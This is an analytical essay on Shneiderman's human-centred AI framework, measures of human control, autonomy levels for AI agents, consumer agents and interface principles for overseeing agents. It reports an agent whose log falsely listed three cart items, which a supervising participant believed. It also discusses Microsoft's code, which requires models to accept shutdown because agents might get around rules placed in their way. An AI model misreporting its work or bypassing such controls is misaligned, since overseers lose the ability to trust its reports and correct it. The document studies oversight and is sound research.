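In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the older list of automation levels, but objects that full automation is still the implied goal. But the stages are a good way to test his own chart, because they show what makes up a high score on both axes.

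His description of a phone camera names several functions. The camera adjusts the aperture and compensates for shaking hands, and it focuses automatically unless the user touches a point on the screen. Users see a live preview, which changes as they move or zoom, and press a button to take the picture. Divided into stages, the work looks roughly like this:

| Function | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
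|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperture | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Steadying the image | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Automatic focus | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Focus by touch | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| Framing | Both | Person | Person | Person |
| Choosing the moment | Person | Person | Person | Machine |

The camera does more than half the work, but photographers who choose the subject, framing and moment can reasonably consider the picture theirs. The camera scores high on both human control and automation because each score is a total over many functions, and the functions the machine performs are mostly different from those the person controls. San Martín explains the camera in the same way: algorithms handle focus, aperture and stabilisation, while the user chooses the framing.

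### Where the trade-off goes

Within a single row of the table, which covers one function, there is still largely a trade-off between human control and automation. If a camera sets the aperture automatically, the photographer has not chosen it. The chart therefore disproves only the claim that more automation in a product as a whole must mean less human control over it.

Writers who adopt the framework sometimes concede this implicitly. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, the review of research on collaboration between people and AI, treats human control and automation as independent axes and calls the trade-off between them a false dichotomy. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), which applies Shneiderman's ideas to dictionary-making, also rejects the trade-off, but then advises editors to find the right balance between automation and control for each subtask.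 The word "balance" implies a single scale running from human control to automation, here applied to smaller pieces of work. For instance, a language model might draft a definition, and a lexicographer would revise it with the help of software that searches a large collection of texts.

Considering the trade-off between human control and automation separately for each function is still useful, because people care more about controlling some functions than others. Hardly anyone wants to steady a photograph by hand, so automating that function takes away nothing most photographers care about and leaves them more attention for framing.

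The trade-off between human control and automation also weakens within a single function if the person and the machine handle different stages. A photographer who touches a face on the camera's screen decides what should be sharp, and the camera moves the lens. The photographer controls the result precisely while doing almost none of the work.

Even a single decision can be both automated and under human control, if control means an ability that the person need not use. Autofocus picks a point by default, and sometimes it picks a bush instead of the friend behind it. Photographers can overrule it, but only if they notice the mistake, know the remedy and have time to apply it. The preview shows the mistake, and Shneiderman himself says that correcting it takes a knowledgeable user. The 737 MAX pilots did not know about MCAS, Brown was not watching the road, and nobody has time to overrule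 an airbag. In such cases, automating the decision removes the person's control over it.

Schrills and Franke also argue that high automation and high human control can coexist, depending on how designers shape the system's outputs, which should help the person to act. They object that the four-stage model treats the human's role as whatever tasks the machine has not yet taken over, and they ask how well human and machine work together. They offer their own model as a framework for future research and have not yet tested its predictions.

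A steering experiment comes closer to a direct test, because a person and a machine can turn the same wheel at once. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology and compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under traded control, a driver who pushed the wheel hard enough took over completely, and the automation regained control after the driver eased off for more than a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. The car drove at 50 kilometres an hour on a two-way road, overtaking slower traffic, and in every automated trial it silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

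Drivers reacted sooner under shared control and kept a longer margin before a collision. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured, because the researchers timed the start of opposing force in one mode and the moment of takeover in the other. This problem does not affect the margin. Some drivers in both modes complained that the wheel pushed against their intentions and felt it was taking control away from them. Shared control works while the driver and the automation steer the same way, but when they steer in different directions, more influence for one means less for the other because the wheel can turn only one way. George and colleagues deliberately used basic versions of both modes, tested a small group of people aged 23 to 36, and regard the results as preliminary.

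### Measuring control

Shneiderman knew that the chart had no units, and in the same 2020 paper he called for objective measures of control and autonomy for particular tasks, which he expected to improve design discussions. Without them, two people can put the same product in different places on the chart. For example, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes a word processor with a spell-checker as low in both automation and control, but Shneiderman cites spell-checking as automation that preserves the user's control. A writer who can reject every correction does seem to have a lot of control.

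One measure already existed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built on the four stages to calculate how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person. In the simplest case, a machine produces a classification, Y, and the person then settles the action, Z. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once an observer knows the machine's output.

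*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the formula to a dairy, where an alarm detects whether there is milk in a container. If the worker always follows the alarm, an observer who knows the alarm's state can predict the action perfectly, and the human share is 0. If the worker's actions are unrelated to the alarm, the share is 1. Suppose the alarm sounds half the time and the worker follows it nine times out of ten, whether or not it sounds. The worker's action has an entropy of one bit, which falls to about 0.47 bits once the observer knows the alarm's state. The worker's share is therefore 0.47, even though the worker departs from the alarm only one time in ten.

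Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who can override every classification. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is, and proved that the human share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. In their calculations, the share drops below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero once it is triple. The share is 40 to 60 per cent when the two are equally good, and 60 to 80 per cent when they are equally poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's own judgement.

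The operator can regain some influence if they and the designers weigh the possible errors very differently, because the operator then has good reason to ignore some of the machine's advice. With a machine three times as sensitive, the operator's share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent in this case.

These results are a problem for the top right of the chart, where the operator keeps full authority by design, but each improvement in the automation reduces what that authority contributes. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. But their formula measures influence, which is narrower than control. Photographers who never correct a good autofocus contribute nothing to the focus, though they could take over at any time. The formula also cannot distinguish obedience from agreement. A dairy worker who inspected every container and always reached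 the same conclusion as a flawless alarm would also score zero.

The model also leaves out time. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only veto it, although a moment's distraction stops the action in the first case and lets it proceed in the second. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calculates the human share from records of what people did, but the method does not apply directly when learning or tiredness changes their behaviour, so the score cannot be taken at face value for many long shifts.

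Another approach is to ask people. After each trial, George and colleagues had their drivers rate, from 1 to 10, whether they felt they had sufficient control. The researchers expected five measures of behaviour to match the ratings: reaction time, the greatest force on the wheel, how often the driver reversed the steering, the jerkiness of the car's path, and the time remaining before a collision. None matched as predicted, and slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings. The researchers suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which may feel more like being in charge.

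Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when it pushed less against their steering, although it was only following a recorded path. A smooth interface can thus make people feel they are partners with a machine that takes no account of their intentions. Shneiderman wants technology to support both safety and self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability. The simulator results suggest that his vertical axis needs at least two measures, one for what people can do and another for what they feel they can do.

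### Limits set in advance for AI agents

The measurement problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They agree with Shneiderman that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user at every step. However, their five roles still form a single scale, on which users do less as the agent does more.

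*Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this work that evaluators should measure how much user involvement an agent requires, as well as its capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) instead rates applications built with the agent framework AutoGen by inspecting their code, which can show where a person is able to intervene but not whether that person understands what the agent is doing.

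Programmers who work with coding agents want to control what an agent can do without supervising each action, a combination that a single scale from human control to automation does not capture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about giving agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in two-thirds of the responses, and 59 per cent included a request for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to determine exactly what an agent could access, change or delete, without having to supervise each action. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described putting certain directories and commands off limits beforehand. Another said that following an agent too closely made the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

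Limits of this kind are interlocks that restrain the machine. They let automation and human control increase together because the person makes the important decisions once, before the work starts, and need not watch every step. They protect only against foreseen dangers, which may be why developers also want to observe and reverse what an agent does. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, found that developers do not want the same level of control over everything.

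Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, offers some support for the two-axis view. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and users grant it more freedom as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, though The Decoder describes the increase as modest. They seem to stop routinely approving actions and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The pattern could have other explanations, since these users also set harder tasks and the product was improving.

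Counting approvals would be a poor way to measure developers' control, because developers may approve code they do not fully understand. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they did this.

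## Tools or teammates

Shneiderman prefers not to call such software an agent because he thinks the word encourages designers to imitate people when their customers would be better off with a tool. He attributes this mistake to confusing the two aims of AI research that he separated in 2020.

### Emulation and application

Shneiderman distinguishes AI science, which aims to reproduce human perception, thought and behaviour in a machine, from AI engineering, which aims to build applications that people find useful. On his project page, he describes both as valuable, but writes that designers "go astray" when they apply lessons from emulating people to useful products. They come to believe that a machine should resemble a person, when a comprehensible, predictable and controllable design might suit its users better.

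Building a robot with legs makes sense for someone who wants to understand walking, but someone who runs a warehouse just wants the boxes moved. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) gives the example of Boston Dynamics, which has put a great deal of effort into humanoid robots. Its commercial product Stretch, which lifts and moves crates, looks nothing like a warehouse worker.

*Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (Hill, 2025), published in the New York Times, recounts an older example of Shneiderman's from banking. In the 1970s he advised a bank that was developing cash machines. Customers were nervous about the machines, so some banks gave them a human character, most famously Tillie the All-Time Teller, whose blonde portrait appeared on the front. Tillie did not last long. The example is a weak guide to chatbots, though, because a portrait does not help people get money from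 a cash machine, whereas some people use a chatbot for the conversation itself.

Large language models also make the two aims harder to separate. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is a kind of emulation, and they run some of the most widely used AI applications to date. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who shapes the behaviour of the chatbot Claude at Anthropic, told Hill that such models have a better idea of what it is to be a human than of what it is to be a tool. Shneiderman's claim still holds if it is about the product rather than the method used to build it. A translation program can use a model that imitates human writing without being presented as a human translator.

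Shneiderman's forecasts have done less well. In 2021 he wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that humanlike social robots remained novelties and that only voice interfaces had succeeded with consumers. By the end of 2025, according to Hill, chatbots that joke and name their favourite colour had hundreds of millions of users.

### Four pairs of metaphors

Shneiderman's book turns the distinction between tools and teammates into four pairs of metaphors for designers. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) notes that the pairs overlap a good deal and that Shneiderman always prefers one side.

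Shneiderman prefers a supertool to an intelligent agent that thinks like a person. His example is the Bloomberg Terminal, which shows financial professionals prices, news and analysis and lets them trade. The trader decides what to look at and how to act. In the abstract of his keynote at CHIIR (2026), a conference on how people search for information, he praises the Terminal for its rich set of options. The Terminal suits trained people who use it all day, but an amateur investing a small inheritance might find it useless.

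Shneiderman prefers tele-bots to teammates. A teammate is a machine, often a robot, that behaves as much as possible like a cooperative colleague. A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates from a distance. With the da Vinci surgical system, for example, a surgeon sits at a console and guides instruments inside the patient's body. In slides from July 2021, Shneiderman quotes the manufacturer: "Robots don't perform surgery." In the same slides he counts NASA's Mars rovers as tele-bots, but they are harder to classify. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to steer around some rocks without waiting for anyone on Earth. Giving it a destination and letting it find the way is quite like giving a job to a competent colleague.

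Shneiderman prefers a control centre to assured autonomy, which means establishing in advance that a machine will behave safely by itself. In a control centre, people watch the machines, intervene when necessary and keep an audit trail, a record of each step to examine after a failure. Shneiderman (2021) used the control centre at Johns Hopkins Hospital as his example in a talk to BayCHI, an HCI group in California.

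Assurance and supervision complement each other, because supervisors cannot cope with machines that fail constantly, and even a thoroughly tested machine will meet situations that nobody tested. Ron Baecker, an HCI researcher who admires the book, raises a more serious problem. In self-driving cars, care for older people and autonomous weapons, there may be too little time for human control, or the people in charge may decide that there is too little. Shneiderman accepts that some machines must respond too quickly for human intervention. The Next Web quotes him as asking for "great care and constant review of performance" in those cases, which is close to a demand for assurance.

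Finally, Shneiderman prefers an **active appliance to a social robot**. A dishwasher, for example, has no face or human body. Its owner loads it, chooses a programme and walks away. As HFES reports, he grants that social robots can entertain people and might provide companionship for older adults, but he sees no reason for a useful household machine to look or talk like a person.

Shneiderman's slides also list the implanted pacemaker as an active appliance, although it acts all day without instructions and scores low on human control in his own framework. The example shows that the pairs combine the question of how humanlike a machine should seem with the separate question of how much it should do on its own initiative. A designer could follow all of Shneiderman's advice about appearance and still build an almost completely autonomous machine.

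The book allows the two sides to be combined. Taylor points to its "combined designs", which join AI algorithms to human-centred thinking. In satellite navigation, for instance, an algorithm works out several routes and the driver picks one. Research on emulation can supply parts for such products, as it did with speech recognition, while the person still directs the product as a whole.

### Responsibility, different strengths and deception

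In his July 2021 slides, Shneiderman argued against treating machines as teammates. He presented them at a workshop on human-AI teaming that the US National Academies held for the Air Force's research laboratory.

He began with responsibility, arguing that only humans are legally and morally liable. The slides quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". This is a good reason not to blame a machine, but people can still delegate to one. Employers answer for much of what their employees do, and someone who sends software to do the shopping can answer for what it buys. Maes had already accepted this in 1997. The argument does require that some person could have known what the machine was doing and could have stopped it.

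Wording can help to identify who made a decision. In 2023, ChatGPT refused one of Shneiderman's requests with a first-person apology. Hill quotes the alternative he proposed, which stated that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. His version is less friendly, but it names the company that made the decision.

His next reason is that people and computers have different strengths. Computers have sophisticated algorithms, huge databases and superhuman sensors, while people have passion, empathy, humility and intuition. A machine that copies a person therefore wastes much of what computers do best. This is a sound argument against imitation but not against teamwork, because good teams usually combine people with different skills, such as a surgeon and an anaesthetist.

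The remaining reason is that humanlike machines mislead their users. When Hill's eight-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT about its favourite food, it answered pizza and added that pizza was perfect for sharing with friends. Shneiderman said such answers were entertaining, "but it's a deceit". Hill cites research in which people believed information more readily when it came from a system that seemed human.

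In his *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), a post to his mailing list, Shneiderman also cites a study that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. People who received flattering answers from an AI system became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they rated those answers as better. The experiment tested flattery, which a system with no name or personality could also produce. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) likewise blames features other than human likeness, including single authoritative answers, opaque reasoning and low barriers to use.

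Even so, deception is the best supported of Shneiderman's three reasons, because it is a claim about how people react, which researchers can test. It may also be the hardest for companies to act on. Lionel Robert, who studies robotics at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a company selling a plain robot would lose to a competitor whose robot jokes and smiles. Banks could drop Tillie without losing customers, but a chatbot company that made a similar change might lose some.

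### The case for teammates

Supporters of teaming start with tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do well alone, and in which the plan keeps changing. Suppose a firefighter and a robot are searching a damaged building, and the robot finds a staircase blocked. An ordinary tool would stop there until its operator noticed. A useful partner would report the blockage and suggest another way up, taking account of the rooms the firefighter has already searched. It would need to coordinate its actions with hers, keep track of a shared plan and report problems without being asked, but it would not need a humanlike appearance or personality.

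Johnson and colleagues organise their method, coactive design, around interdependence. Shneiderman partly shares their criticism of the levels of automation. For each part of a job, designers ask what each party can do, how the other could help, and what the two must therefore be able to tell each other. The help may be essential, as when a robot needs someone to open a door, or optional but valuable, as when the robot mentions smoke that a firefighter has not seen.

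Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this analysis: observability, predictability and directability. These look almost identical to Shneiderman's comprehensible, predictable and controllable, but he applies them only to the machine, while coactive design applies them in both directions. The firefighter has to understand and predict the robot, and the robot also needs some model of what the firefighter is doing, so that it does not send her to a room she has just left. Giving the robot such a model brings back the software that Shneiderman objected to in 1997 because it monitors its users and infers what they want.

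The National Academies committee behind the 2021 workshop favoured teaming in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), but it did not treat the AI system as the person's equal and wanted people to remain in charge of the team. This greatly weakens the objection about responsibility, because human teams also have leaders, who stay in command even when a junior member suggests a better plan.

The case draws on psychological research on human teams, whose members do better if they share a mental model, an understanding of the work that lets them anticipate one another without constant discussion. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* divides such a model into four parts: the task, the equipment, each member's abilities, and who does what and when. In the burning building, the firefighter would need to know that the robot's heat sensor gives false alarms near pipes, and the robot's model would need to include the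 fact that she makes the final decision about entering a room. The review proposes that explanations from the machine and adaptation on both sides build this understanding over time.

This is a plausible extension of a well-established finding, but a person's mental model of colleagues includes a sense of what they intend and care about. Experiments with machines are needed to show whether a mental model of a machine brings the same benefits. The review also suggests that designers who think they are building a tool will prioritize control, while those who think they are building a partner may prioritize autonomy and fluent conversation. If so, the metaphor matters in practice. The review presents this effect as likely, without an experiment that gives two design teams different metaphors and compares their products.

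Maes argued in 1997 that overloaded people have to delegate, which extends the case for AI as a teammate to software that takes initiative. Her view has become mainstream in parts of the industry. The IEEE Computer Society describes AI agents as the new interface, where users state a goal and leave the planning and the work to the software. Ryen White, a search researcher whom Shneiderman discusses in his mailing-list post, values agents because they spare users from breaking a large task into smaller ones.

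Askell gives a different reason for wanting more than a tool. She told Hill that a spanner never objects that "This shouldn't be built", and a tool-like chatbot might fail to resist a dangerous request. Shneiderman's interlocks guard only against dangers their designers foresaw. Askell wants Claude to recognise bad requests that nobody listed in advance and to explain its refusals, which requires something that works like judgement, whatever happens inside the machine.

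Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking, rejects both metaphors as they stand. In December 2025, he and Lynda Tamine argued that talk of "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens and obscures accountability and labour. But when Shneiderman wrote to him that AI was just a tool, or a supertool, Shah replied that this could understate the stakes. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote, nor does it weaken their motivation to learn. In his view, AI systems do both because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He thought "supertool" captured the point better than "tool".

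Apart from whether machines should seem humanlike, the two camps agree on more than their slogans imply. Both want predictable machines and people in charge. They disagree about whether a machine should build a model of its user and act on it before the user asks. The case for this is strong for the firefighter's robot, because the firefighter is busy and the danger is immediate. It is weaker for a writer or an analyst, who has time to explore and may learn from doing so.

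### The consumer agents of 2026

Shneiderman and Maes were due to resume their debate on 4 November 2026 at UIST, an HCI conference in Detroit. The organisers wrote in their announcement that neither side had won the original debate. Direct manipulation remained the foundation of touch screens and creative tools, while Maes's agents had come into use under other names, such as recommender systems and personalisation. By then, large companies were also selling agents that they described much as Maes originally had.

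OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. It first offered them only to Pro subscribers (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Muse is Meta's rival AI assistant.

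OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask", which matches Maes's description of a proactive agent almost word for word. In one of its examples, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, says the agents work "without any supervision or assistance". In this example, the Dot does find the opportunity and prepare the claim by itself, but it then waits for permission, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Ortiz notes that purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature, also need the user's approval.

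Dots therefore mix Shneiderman's categories. They act on their own initiative, as agents do, but have something like an interlock at the point of payment. OpenAI also still gives them personality by illustrating them as colourful fuzzy characters.

How much control the approval provides depends on the task. The refund is easy to judge, because the user knows the television and has little to lose. In another of OpenAI's examples, a Dot watches several websites for apartments within the user's budget and preferences. The user can reject whatever it finds, but may never see the apartments it passed over, or learn that another $50 a month would double the number of options. Shneiderman's 1997 display of young offenders' records illustrated the same benefit of seeing everything at once. Someone who approves a single recommendation is responsible for the choice without knowing much about the alternatives.

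In his mailing-list post, Shneiderman proposes for 2026 that language models be given a control panel. People would begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with buttons, sliders and check boxes. AI would set the defaults, adjust them to the context and make recommendations. He points out that most users do not know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles, and so never ask for them. A panel would let them recognise an option instead of remembering it. He models the idea on websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels.

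Those websites work because the choices are familiar and the customer has already decided to make one. For the apartment search, a panel with sliders for rent and distance may well be better than a list of matches. It would not help the person in OpenAI's first example, whose internet bill has risen without their noticing, because nobody opens a control panel for a problem they don't know they have. Software that takes the initiative is most valuable for neglected chores like this one, and a mistaken suggestion does little harm as long as the software has to ask before acting.

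Shneiderman believes his interface would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks and turn experts into "SuperExperts", but he has presented only a design, with no test of it. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. After hearing Shneiderman's keynote, White agreed that the question was how to keep people empowered, in control and learning, and found it especially interesting now that agents can work on long, complex tasks.

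### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for the models it builds in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft AI's 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

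Shneiderman could endorse that ranking, but the draft code does not treat the models as tools. It includes a rule that they must accept being switched off, which a tool such as a dishwasher does not need. Microsoft needs the rule because its models pursue goals through many steps and might find a way past an obstacle that a person put there on purpose. The code agrees with Shneiderman about who should be in charge, but with his opponents about what the machines are like. Control panels and approval buttons would not be enough for such a system, since they work only if the model does not bypass them.

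Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The ranking will matter most when control and convenience conflict. For example, if an agent could complete a booking only by evading a website's restrictions, it would have to stop and return the unfinished job to the user. People who pay for an agent to save effort may prefer a competitor's product that carries on.

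## Interface rules that keep people in charge

When an agent stops partway through a booking, its user can finish the job only if she knows what it has already booked, what she can still change and where it got stuck. In his February 2020 draft, Shneiderman set out six design rules, the Prometheus Principles, for interfaces that keep people informed and able to intervene. He expects the rules to make highly automated machines comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

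### The six Prometheus Principles

Breaking any of the rules takes away something that people need to be able to do:

- Consistent interfaces let people form, express and revise their intent. If a button did different things on different screens, people could not plan ahead from what they had learned. If they could not revise a request, they would be stuck with their first attempt at saying what they want.
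- A continuous visual display shows the objects and actions of interest. Without it, people have to remember what is there and what they can do with it.
- Rapid, incremental and reversible actions let people experiment. Nobody can safely try something out if each attempt is slow, large or permanent.
- Informative feedback acknowledges each action. Without it, people cannot tell whether the machine has registered a command, and may give it twice.
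- Progress indicators show the current status. Without them, people cannot tell a slow machine from a stuck one, or decide whether to wait.
- Completion reports confirm that the machine has finished. Without them, people do not know when to check the result against what they asked for.

The rules on display and reversible actions come almost unchanged from direct manipulation, Shneiderman's theory of 1983. Progress indicators and completion reports matter more for automation. A driver who turns the wheel sees the result at once, whereas someone who starts a dishwasher waits an hour for it. Shneiderman warns that applying the rules usually involves trade-offs. Asking people to confirm every step, for example, gives them plenty of feedback but slows them down. He therefore wants designers to test their choices and experts in the field to monitor the finished system.

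### A lift journey

Shneiderman illustrates the rules with a lift. A visitor on the ground floor wants to reach the sixth. Beside the doors she finds up and down buttons, as she would in most other buildings, so she knows how to express what she wants. She presses "up" and the button lights up, which is feedback. A display shows which floor the lift is on, so she can judge how long she will wait. A tone sounds and the doors open.

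Inside, she presses 6. That button lights up too, the doors close, and the display counts the floors. At the sixth floor, a tone sounds again and the doors open, signalling that the trip is complete. If the buttons did not light up, she would wonder whether to press again, and if the display were blank, she would wonder whether to take the stairs.

Reversibility is harder to find in this journey, and Shneiderman does not point it out. A passenger who presses the wrong number can press another, and one who gets out too early can call the lift back. Passengers usually cannot reverse the lift between floors, but a mistake delays them by only a minute or so.

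The lift is an easy case for the rules because a passenger only has to give a floor number and can see at a glance whether she has reached it. Travel arrangements are harder to specify and check.

### Booking a trip through an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for less than €600. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that has most of the controls they would need. The prototype can browse the web, write and run code, and work with files.

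Magentic-UI first proposes a plan, a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or type a message asking for changes, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. If she is booking a flight, she might add that she cannot land after nine in the evening, or tell the agent to use the airline's own website. She forms and revises her intent as she works on the plan, when a misunderstanding is easier to correct than after an hour of searching.

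While the agent works, one part of the screen shows the web browser it is operating and another describes its actions. A progress bar shows how many steps of the plan are complete. The user can pause the agent at any point, choose a different seat herself in that browser, and then hand back control.

Before each action, a component called the action guard decides whether the user has to approve it. Developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent has to ask before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling, which never is. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, and in such cases a language model decides whether to ask. A payment should trigger a request for approval, ideally showing the total price and the cancellation terms.

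Once the user has paid, whether she can undo a booking depends on the companies involved. She may be able to cancel the hotel free of charge until the day before, but not the cheap flight. A useful final report would therefore list the booking references, the amount she paid, the cancellation deadlines and anything the agent failed to do. Magentic-UI ends with a written answer and any files it produced, and the user can review its actions or ask further questions.

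Feng and colleagues would call the user a collaborator on the plan, an observer during the search and an approver at the payment, so a single task takes her through three of their five levels of autonomy. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) describes this arrangement better by distinguishing time frames of control. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers schedule maintenance by the week. The travel agent can likewise control each click while its user controls the dates, the budget and the decision to pay.

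### Actions that nobody can undo

Replacing undo with approval gives users less protection, because they have to spot a mistake in the few seconds before they click. Someone who can undo a booking may notice the mistake the next morning and still fix it, but someone who has approved a non-refundable fare can't.

Designers also have to decide how often a system should ask for approval. Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for an hour each. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. These preferences roughly follow how easily an action can be undone, since a user can remove an item from a cart. Two people preferred more requests than were strictly necessary, and several found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

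When the agent sought approval, four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no. Four wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. A designer can let users undo the agent's own work in this way, but not changes that have happened elsewhere in the meantime. For example, a flight may have sold out by the time the user goes back to the second step.

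The action guard has a further weakness in its middle category, where a button marked "Continue" may open another page or complete a purchase. If the language model misjudges the button, the user never sees a request for approval. A rule meant to keep the user in charge therefore depends on the judgement of another AI system.

### More than a person can read

One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose". People use agents to save attention, so many will want to check the work afterwards, but a complete record of a long task is tedious to read.

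*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 tasks that AI agents had carried out on the web. Two researchers marked the steps a person would need to verify each answer. The agents took 12.26 steps on average, of which only 3.09 were needed. Most of the others were loading home pages, scrolling, failed actions and unsuccessful searches. An interface that displays every step therefore makes the useful quarter harder to find.

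A plan, by contrast, can show the user too little. In three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps. Two steps are easy to read but leave out most of the decisions that the agent will make.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The first appears to draw on the same sessions as the Magentic-UI paper, since the tasks and several quotations match, so the two papers do not count as independent evidence. Participants, all employees of a large technology company, supervised the agent on three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

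Even with a person supervising, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart while the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

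The agent gave this user feedback and a report of completion, but both were false. A lift's floor display depends on where the lift is, while the agent's log was a language model's description of its own work. Shneiderman's rules assume that feedback reflects the state of the machine, and designers of agents have to ensure that it does. They could, for example, build the final report from the shop's cart or the airline's confirmation instead of the agent's description.

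In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A process overview encourages this mistake because a sensible plan can hide a badly executed step.

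The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. When participants overlooked an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A clearer report can therefore make people feel more in control without making them better at catching mistakes.

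Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that lets people act on the evidence as well as read it. It picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters, searches and scroll position. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can correct the city on the page and see the right results without starting again. In a study with 14 participants, HANSEL reduced the time and effort that people needed. The comparison covers only tasks that they completed correctly, so it does not show that HANSEL helps people catch more errors. HANSEL also misses about one in seven of the pages that matter, and a user who trusts its selection may never look for them.

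Both projects used agents that are now well behind the best. The agents in the HANSEL recordings completed only about 40 per cent of their test tasks. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but this could make reviewing them harder since, as Shneiderman acknowledges, people struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. Even a perfectly accurate agent would need review, because participants often changed their minds during a task about what counted as a good result. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

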